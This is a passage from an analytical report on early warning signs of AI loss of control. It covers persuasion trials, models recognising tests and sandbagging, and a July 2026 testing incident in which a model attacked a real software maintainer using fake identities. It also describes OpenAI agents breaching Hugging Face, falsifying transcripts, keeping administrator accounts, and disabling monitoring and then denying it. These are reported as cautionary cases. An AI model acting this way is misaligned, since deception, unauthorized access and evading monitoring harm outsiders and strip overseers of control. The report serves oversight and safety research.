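The 81% in the last row means that where a human opponent would persuade half the audience, the model would persuade about 64%. Salvi and colleagues found no clear advantage for a model without personal details. In the much larger British trials, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point on average. The largest gains came from training a model specifically to persuade, which raised its effect by up to 51%, and from having it present a lot of information. The more persuasive versions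 also tended to be less accurate. Between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

These are big effects for political messages, which usually move people very little. But they are a long way from control of an official.

A survey participant risks nothing by moving a slider, while an official who gives an AI access to a payment network may lose a job or go to prison. The official also has days to think it over and colleagues who can object. Institutions also tend to require more than one signature. If an AI had a 10% chance of persuading any one official, and a change needed approval from three officials deciding independently, it would succeed once in a thousand attempts. The officials might not be independent, particularly if they all took advice from the same AI.

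But the trials are less reassuring in two respects. They report averages, and an AI seeking access to a system doesn't need to persuade the average person. A mean shift of 10 points could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, and the AI could choose whom to approach. It could also build trust over months of useful work, whereas the participants chatted for minutes with a system they had no reason to rely on.

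An earlier experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), is closer to the official's situation. People made a business decision under time pressure with help from a model that secretly steered them toward the wrong choice. The more aggressive models changed more decisions but also aroused more suspicion. Uuk and colleagues consider this test more realistic than the debate trial, though it still covers only a small part of what persuasion could involve.

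Persuasion isn't itself leverage, even when it fully succeeds, because a persuaded official complies willingly. It could lead to leverage by getting an AI into a role where removing the AI later would do damage. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a misaligned AI convinces the authorities that its training worked, and at first it needs little besides persuasion.

### How two frameworks treat persuasion

OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion. OpenAI chose instead to handle it through usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of people who use its products for influence operations.

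Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability level for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. A model reaches this level if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. DeepMind described the work as exploratory.

The same test result could therefore trigger a formal review at Google DeepMind and have no consequence under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's decision not to set a threshold is defensible, since nobody knows what score on a persuasion test would signal a catastrophe, but it leaves no agreed point at which a rising score becomes a warning. Both companies also treat persuasion mainly as something people might misuse, so neither approach clearly covers a model that talks its own overseers into relaxing a rule.

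### Ability, access and inclination

Suppose two copies of the same model score equally well on a hacking test. One runs on a computer with no network connection, while the other maintains the payment network's software and has the passwords. Only the second is near a chokepoint, but the test doesn't measure that difference. A high score matters more for leverage when the model also has access, so a list of which models run which systems would make the scores much more informative.

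The scores also don't show whether a model is inclined to use an ability against people's wishes. AISI calls testing for this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what a model can do. Evaluators have to create situations in which a model might misbehave without prompting it to, and decide whether any misbehavior was intentional.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. The models couldn't reliably tell the resulting transcripts from records of real use. The researchers found no sabotage, but AISI acknowledges that the method might miss a sophisticated model that held back until it was confident of succeeding.

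In April 2026 the institute repeated the exercise with newer models and again found that none of them started sabotage on their own. It also gave them work in which sabotage was already under way. AISI reports that Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) notes that most of these continuations were covert. The result shows that a model can pass the first, more natural test and still continue sabotage that is already under way, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview has hidden plans.

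Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer by exploiting a mistake in the test may look better at the intended task than it is, but its cheating shows that it will break rules to reach a goal.

### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is probably the most troublesome of these limits. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A model might deliberately score badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better when it detects a test.

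Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity as well as its written output. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests, the model's internal activity reflected the possibility that it might be in a test. The figure was higher in the situations most relevant here, such as those involving resistance to shutdown or a lot of autonomy.

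Because of that unevenness, the average level of awareness can look tolerable while the most important results are nearly useless. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 29% of runs, evaluators will measure a rate of 7.1%, which is a bit low but still alarming. If it suspects a test in 95% of the shutdown scenarios, they will measure 0.5% there and may conclude that the problem is rare.

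Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. AISI ran an openly available AI agent in a closed environment on its own research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model that recognizes a test may not exploit that knowledge. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, measured both in 13 leading models on scales from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation but only 0.18 for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The low sandbagging score is somewhat encouraging, but a model skilled at sandbagging might also hide that skill on this test.

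Some of Mythos Preview's worst behavior appeared only after testing, while Anthropic's staff were using and monitoring early versions. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before such internal use, but conceded that a short review could hardly reproduce long tasks on a live network. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that evaluation before release is still necessary but should no longer be the main safeguard, and that staged release and continuous monitoring should have a larger role.

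### The July 2026 incident

A model that mistakes reality for a test can still do harm, as AISI learned in July 2026. Its evaluators had asked models to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. They had deliberately left internet access on and switched the cyber safeguards off, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

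AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attack failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. The researchers couldn't tell at first how far the model believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

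To find out, AISI replayed the episode and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. In some versions, AISI edited the summary to state that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

When the UK's AI safety institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 about the attack separately, the model often answered that it would be harmful. But when AISI let the model continue, it attacked just as often as before, even after learning that the target was real. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how the model justified this by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI calls this motivated reasoning,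 meaning that the model reached the conclusion that suited its task and then argued for it.

If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a test, evidence that it wasn't should have lowered the attack rate. The rate didn't fall, so the belief looks more like an excuse than a cause. The institute cautions that a model's written reasoning alone can't establish what caused its actions.

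The behavior was more common in some models than in others. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested, so the drop may reflect better behavior or better recognition of tests. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

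The incident is evidence of what Mythos 5 is inclined to do under pressure to finish a task. Nothing in it suggests that the model was trying to gain leverage over anyone, and OpenAI's agents don't seem to have been trying to either when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face that same month. But an AI that attacks outsiders to pass a test could end up controlling something important for an equally trivial reason.

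It also shows that evaluators learn little by asking a model to assess an action. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a questionnaire about harm. Uuk and colleagues likewise recommend that regulators prioritize tests of behavior over tests that rely on models' descriptions of themselves.

### How good is the evidence overall?

Uuk and colleagues published the most systematic assessment of this research in October 2026. They collected 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and persuasion. Three of the researchers independently scored each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all the important aspects and produced findings that would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

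Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible" and gave the evidence on loss of control as a whole the same rating. The rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. No study received the top mark for applicability outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues attribute the weak rating to the immaturity of evaluation science and say explicitly that it doesn't mean the risk is low.

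Their strict scoring can mislead. A study with one serious weakness counts as "speculative" even if its findings were alarming, so it gets the same label as a study that found nothing. More lenient scoring would have raised deception and agency (the ability to pursue goals independently) to "highly plausible". But the researchers chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones, so the collection may exaggerate the danger.

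The assessment was also out of date when it appeared, because its search for studies had ended fourteen months earlier, in August 2025. If cyber capability doubled every 4.7 months, it grew about eightfold in that time. The reviewers rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", largely because of a careful 2025 study in which models failed the tests. This rating is hard to reconcile with the 2026 results for Mythos Preview or with the average of 0.71 that Huang and colleagues found.

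The main problem with using such a standard for warning is that the evidence it requires may never arrive in time. Uuk and colleagues point out that nobody can responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions. Anyone who waits for a "highly plausible" rating before acting may therefore be waiting for an accident. The July incident was roughly this kind of accident, because it happened under realistic conditions that a responsible experiment would have excluded. A "weakly plausible" rating is a good reason to fund better tests and closer monitoring, but it can't be used to decide when to act. The review also leaves out control that people hand over voluntarily, so it doesn't apply to that half of the chokepoint route.

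In a November 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues try to combine the separate tests into a single prediction. They borrow criminology's idea that harmful conduct results from a combination of motive, ability and weak supervision. They measure 13 aspects of behavior with 29 tasks.

| Factor | Aspects |
|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favor of AI, sycophancy |
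| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber capability, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage |

The overall score is the product of three factors, each the average of its aspects. A model with factor scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 gets about 0.10. Multiplying reflects the view that a model needs all three factors to be dangerous, so a very capable model with no bad motives would score zero. But measuring one factor too low also makes the whole score too low, and evasion is the factor a deceptive model would have most reason to hide.

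To check the score, the researchers built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each. They counted a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and a second AI system monitoring it didn't catch it. Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation was 0.84, but with only 13 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. For individual scenarios instead of averages, the correlation fell to 0.57, which means the score accounted for about a third of the variation.

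General ability didn't explain the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro showed similar capability, but Gemini 3 Pro failed considerably more often, which the researchers attribute to differences in how the two evade monitoring. If they are right, a framework that tracks only capability will miss much of what makes one model riskier than another.

The score also helped the researchers reduce failures. For one model, they trained away the worst motives and told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect. Together these steps cut the failure rate from 32% to 22%.

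So far they have shown only a correlation, which falls short of prediction. Some correlation was to be expected, because each scenario combines one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the same list that produces the score. The failures happened in simulations, and the study compares models at a single point in time without following any of them toward a real loss of control. The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, but nobody knows what value would be dangerous.

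A regulator could use a score like this to decide which of several models to watch most closely, and a sharp rise from one version to the next would be a reason to delay giving the new version access to critical systems. The score would not show whether a model already had that access.

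## Unauthorized access to computer systems as a warning sign

Computer logs can often show which systems a model has already entered, which a capability test can't. Before an AI could seize a chokepoint, it would have to use computers, credentials, data or money without authorization. Logging in, changing a permission or renting a server normally leaves a record, and security teams already search those records for intruders. These signs can appear within hours, while some labor statistics take a year or more. In the best-documented case of 2026, the signs appeared early, but the people who saw them didn't recognize what they were.

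### Who holds the records

| Record | Who holds it | What would look anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | The organization that runs the system | An account active from a new place, or one password in use by hundreds of programs |
| Permissions | The system's administrators | An administrator account that no employee created |
| Network traffic | The organization and its cloud or internet provider | Connections from a machine that should have none |
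| Computing bills | The cloud provider and its customer | Servers nobody ordered, or usage that continues after a job ends |
| Payments | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | Purchases of phone numbers or server time with no identifiable buyer |
| Transcripts of the AI's reasoning and commands | Whoever runs the model | Steps that have nothing to do with the assigned task |

No single organization holds all of these records. A bank can see that someone paid for a server but not what the server did. The cloud company can see that the server was heavily used but can't tell whether a person asked for it.

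A log entry is anomalous only relative to what is normal for that system. Suppose the AI that maintains a payment network's software logs in 400 times a night, and in one session it copies the list of people who can approve large transfers. The account, hour and machine are all the usual ones. Only someone who knew that software maintenance doesn't require the list would find the entry suspicious. An AI with broad permissions is therefore harder to catch than an outside intruder, because so much of what it does is allowed.

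### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the episode to May, when an agent in training couldn't find a file it needed and left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

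OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the unauthorized access. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool flagged probing of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server. While investigating the outage, responders found an administrator account that no employee had made. They rebuilt the server, restricted access to it and let the tests resume on July 7, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

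Between July 11 and 13, AI agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied private code and took credentials for several internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted through the company's security alerts, and the combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16, without knowing whose AI was responsible.

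At first, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were behind the intrusion either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists this among the report's main revelations. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network led its responders back to ExploitGym. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

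OpenAI understood what was happening eight weeks after its staff first saw it. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in, which would have been useful lead time. But it wasn't a warning by Grabo's standard, because it never reached the people who could act on it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't know in early July that the message board was significant, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

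The responders' decision on June 27 is more understandable than it seems in hindsight, because the alert was for hacking and they were running a hacking test. Stopping that run might not have prevented the July break-in either, since the agents in the later runs came from a model that had picked up the habit of using message boards during training.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

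### What the outside investigators found

Three researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board in July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes only about 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. A safety check just before public release would have come too late for the research model, if it happened at all.

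The agents themselves were also a possible source of warning. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Yet in about 1,300 transcripts the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it. Others posted their concerns on the message board.

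In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of what happened. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents meant to fool an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that agents altered the transcripts OpenAI gave it, though the two statements may refer to different logs. Investigators can't treat a transcript as an independent record if the agent can edit it. Hugging Face's server logs were more trustworthy in this respect because another company kept them.

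Even accurate records can be too long for people to read. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events to analyze. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company then used an openly available model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided, and relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the transcripts.

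Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to that arrangement and to OpenAI's power to set the scope and redact the text. One quoted the investigators' footnote about an AI analyst that had failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was deceptive. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it, and that OpenAI invited the team back twice when the first set of data proved incomplete. The scope is the more serious limitation, because the investigators covered little outside the week of July 7 to 13 and couldn't examine whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern.

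### How long outsiders waited

Hugging Face discovered its intruders within days because it was monitoring its systems, but other organizations didn't learn of theirs until a developer told them. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, with the earliest case in April. A setup mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they weren't.

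In one of those runs, a model published a software package that ran on fifteen strangers' computers during the hour it was available. The model had also tried and failed to get money to pay for a phone number. The records had existed for up to three months, but no one had checked them for this kind of behavior. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of a thousand runs would have had only a 4% chance of including even one.

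Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay matters more than the damage because, if an AI had entered a system that hospitals or pharmacies couldn't work without, the government would have needed those months to check for hidden accounts and prepare a fallback.

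The UK AI Security Institute published an account of its July incident much sooner, a week after its security team noticed unusual traffic. It had run the tests itself, so it didn't have to wait for a developer to explain them.

In October, ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) separately reports that outside testers found gaps in that monitoring.

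These agents were doing assigned work with permissions they already had, so they weren't intruders in the ordinary sense. But control over monitoring is more useful to a misaligned AI than control over most other things. After an agent has weakened monitoring, a week without alerts could mean that nothing happened or that the monitoring missed something. Companies can reduce this problem by sending alerts about monitoring changes to a separate system that the agents can't modify.

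### Finishing a task or keeping control

To learn why the agents attacked Hugging Face, METR had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in how the test's automated scorer worked, 89 in finding solutions to their tasks, 66 in obtaining credentials or other shared resources, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

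The agents could have scored well without the attack. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to generate the answer to any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these answers. They kept going because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them.

Figures from OpenAI also suggest that the agents were mainly trying to finish their tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. If the agents had simply wanted access to other computers, those with easy tasks would probably have joined in much more often.

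But agents with a limited motive can still create lasting access. In June, agents gave themselves persistent administrator accounts on OpenAI's server. In July, OpenAI removed 22 such accounts. On July 19, agents based on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. This could happen without any agent planning to outlast its task. Many agents also shared tools and credentials they didn't need for their own tasks, and some accepted the risk of failing so that others could learn something. A group that collects access because it might be useful to somebody has a broader motive than an agent looking for one answer.

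Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish an AI that is finishing a task from one that wants lasting control:

- **What happens when the task goes away.** Investigators can replay the episode with a solvable task, or hand over the answer. A model that only wants to finish should lose interest in the break-in. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating did seem to lose interest in Hugging Face after the agents it sent to look found no connection to the programs they were supposed to hack, though its transcript ends soon afterwards.
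- **What the AI keeps.** Unused credentials, paid-up servers or a copy of its own weights are hard to explain by a task that is over. An extra account is weaker evidence, because an agent might create one just to avoid logging in again.
- **Whom it hides from.** METR found frequent reasoning about how to get past automated checks, but only rare and weak signs of an attempt to hide from people. An AI seeking lasting control would have more reason to worry about people, who can shut it down.
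- **Which systems it chooses.** Access to backups, monitoring or the accounts of people who can switch the AI off would be more worrying than access to a file of test answers.

None of these points is decisive. A capable AI that wanted control could limit itself to access that a task seemed to justify. The lack of evidence of hiding is also less reassuring than it seems, because METR acknowledges that its scans might have missed stronger examples.

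Whatever the motive, the agents at Hugging Face never had leverage in this report's sense. The company revoked their credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and carried on. Refusing them took some hard work, and might have been far harder if the agents had altered the models and software that other companies download from Hugging Face, but the company found no sign of that.

### Human attackers leave similar traces

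When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried it out, but it assumed an attacker was behind the system and reported the break-in to the police. That was reasonable, and its own logs could not have shown whether the assumption was correct.

Parallel execution, repeated actions and routes that no human would take can distinguish a machine from a person at a keyboard, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. But these signs don't reveal who chose the goal, and a criminal who uses an AI agent will produce all of them. Elastic, which sells security software, notes that the stages of the Hugging Face attack were familiar and that existing detection rules already cover them. Familiar stages make such an attack easier to detect but harder to attribute.

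People attacked computer systems much more often in the fall of 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, and AI probably played a part in many of them, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The regulator had received fewer than 200 reports a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen at least sevenfold.

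Machine-speed activity becomes weaker evidence of an AI acting without an attacker's direction as more human attackers use AI agents. Suppose one intrusion in a thousand is the work of such an undirected AI, and 95% of these AI intrusions show machine-speed activity. If 5% of human attacks show it too, the likelihood ratio is 19, and seeing such activity raises the probability of an undirected AI from 0.1% to about 1.9%. If human attackers adopt AI agents until half of their attacks show machine-speed activity, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.9 and the probability rises only to about 0.2%.

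The best evidence about who chose the goal is usually the instructions the AI received. A developer that runs the model can look them up, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. If a criminal runs an openly available model on private computers, investigators may never see the instructions. Even when a company's own trusted AI takes the action, a person may have directed it, as in the October theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which hackers hijacked an internal AI tool.

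Victims can still narrow down who or what broke in by looking at what the intruder was after. Most criminals want something they can sell, ransom or spy on, so it would be unusual for one to ignore customer data and search for test answers. But victims might not be able to distinguish an AI stealing money to rent computers from a human thief.

### A scale from 0 to 5

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, offer a way to sort incidents like these. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and adapt the method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an attack. They propose seven indicators:

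| Indicator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing hidden goals while appearing to be aligned |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or other resources beyond what people allowed |
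| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing the wrong goal after training that seemed to succeed |
| Model and behavior drift | Gradually losing alignment while in use |

Security records can show unauthorized resource acquisition more directly than the other indicators, most of which require someone to interpret what the AI was doing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest looking for unusual requests between programs, unexpected network connections, odd requests for permission and attempts to take data out.

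The indicators feed into a scale of warning levels:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators observed anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several real-world incidents, or two or more indicators in the same system |
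| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale |

In August the Institute rated the incidents at Hugging Face, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute Level 2. It reasoned that they had affected real systems and that all involved acquiring resources without authorization. The Medicare and monitoring cases weren't public yet.

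The published criteria would support other answers. All three incidents began in controlled tests, which points to Level 1, though the victims' systems were real. The Institute identifies two indicators in the Hugging Face case, enough for Level 3. It identifies three in the UK case, where an agent created fake identities to get malicious code accepted, and having three indicators in a single case is one of the criteria for Level 4. The Medicare breach seems to belong at Level 2 if it was isolated, or Level 3 if it was part of a pattern with the others. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring are the hardest to classify. There were only two cases, which suggests Level 2, but Level 4 includes behavior that actively undermines safety mechanisms, and one agent lied about what it had done.

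Part of the difficulty is that "and/or" joins the detailed criteria within each level, so it is unclear how many an incident has to meet. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma gives a simpler test for the boundary between Levels 3 and 4: whether people can still reverse the situation. By that test, none of the 2026 cases reaches Level 4, since people regained control each time. This is probably the better reading, and it is closer to the question of leverage, but reversibility is the hardest thing to judge from the first few log entries.

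The scale has two other weaknesses as a warning of leverage. First, the level can rise just because companies search more carefully for incidents, as Anthropic did, and a company that never looks stays at Level 0. Second, the levels below 5 don't depend on what the affected system does. Intrusions into a hobbyist's website and a power grid's control room could both count as isolated incidents at Level 2, although only the second would put an AI near a chokepoint. Anyone using the scale to warn of leverage should also record how many people depend on the affected system and how quickly they could replace it.

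### When developers have to report

Two sets of rules now include deadlines for reporting AI incidents to governments. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most powerful AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

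| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

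The deadlines are short enough to be useful, but they run only from when the developer discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on July 20 and disclosed it publicly on July 21, four days before a five-day deadline would have expired. A deadline could not have shortened the nine days in which OpenAI didn't know its agents were involved. It also wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's April case until someone searched the old test runs.

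SB 53 also defines critical incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured no one, and whether it met the deception definition is debatable. The agent that lied about weakening OpenAI's monitoring comes closer to meeting that definition, but the higher risk would still have to be shown. The EU code covers cyberattacks more clearly, although it is less clear how it applies to a research model that a company never puts on the market.

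Under both sets of rules, reports go to regulators, not to the organization whose computers the AI entered. A report to California or EU regulators wouldn't necessarily have reached the Australian government. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, and California is to publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027.

The most useful early signals may not qualify as incidents. The probing that OpenAI's security tool caught on June 27 had harmed nobody, and neither set of rules would clearly have required a report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR proposal that would cover more of these cases. Companies would systematically log their agents' misbehavior and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers, to learn what motives drove the agents and how training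 produced those motives. A log of near misses would have recorded the May sighting, the June alert and the July outage together before the agents reached Hugging Face.

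## Critical functions handed to AI with permission

When an operator knowingly puts an AI system in charge of a critical function, as the payment network did, security teams have no break-in to find because the AI, unlike the agents that entered Hugging Face, has permission for every login. The AI may need only abilities that evaluators have already seen, and the function may be too small a part of GDP to show up in economic statistics. The operator gradually becomes less able to manage without the AI, and neither capability tests nor access logs measure this dependence.

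AI research is the best-documented example, because AI companies are handing it to their own products and have begun to publish figures. It is also an unusually sensitive function to hand over, since an AI that did most of a company's research could influence how the company trains its next models, which would affect everyone who uses them.

### How much of AI research AI does

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software, Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026. Meta set a target for the middle of the year under which 65% of engineers in its core product groups would produce more than three quarters of their code with AI, according to Mint's *If AI can code, why are Big Tech founders coding again?*

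These shares are weak evidence of who has control. An engineer who has AI write every line, but reads it all and rejects what looks wrong, still decides what goes into the product. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it. In it, the company also concedes that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

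In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra suggested a better measure, the share of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed. That share would reflect how far a company defers to its AI as well as what the AI can do. Research is slower when people have to approve everything, so Cotra expects management and review to pass to AI before any very rapid acceleration. Companies weren't reporting the figure at the time.

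Anthropic has published an automation index that grades its research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (no human involved). At level 4, an AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude did 26% of the work at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached level 5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such an index and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

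The supervision is largely automated too. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. According to Business Today, one or two transcripts per thousand were flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People therefore saw at most about one transcript in a million by this route. Researchers presumably read much of what their own agents produce, but Anthropic could hardly go back to having people check everything.

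OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more modest figures. It estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring a training run but in only 25% when writing the code that serves finished models to users. The Decoder describes a case in which OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a brief prompt, and the model chose the settings and chips for another model's post-training (the later stage of training) and ran the script.

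### What the speed-up implies

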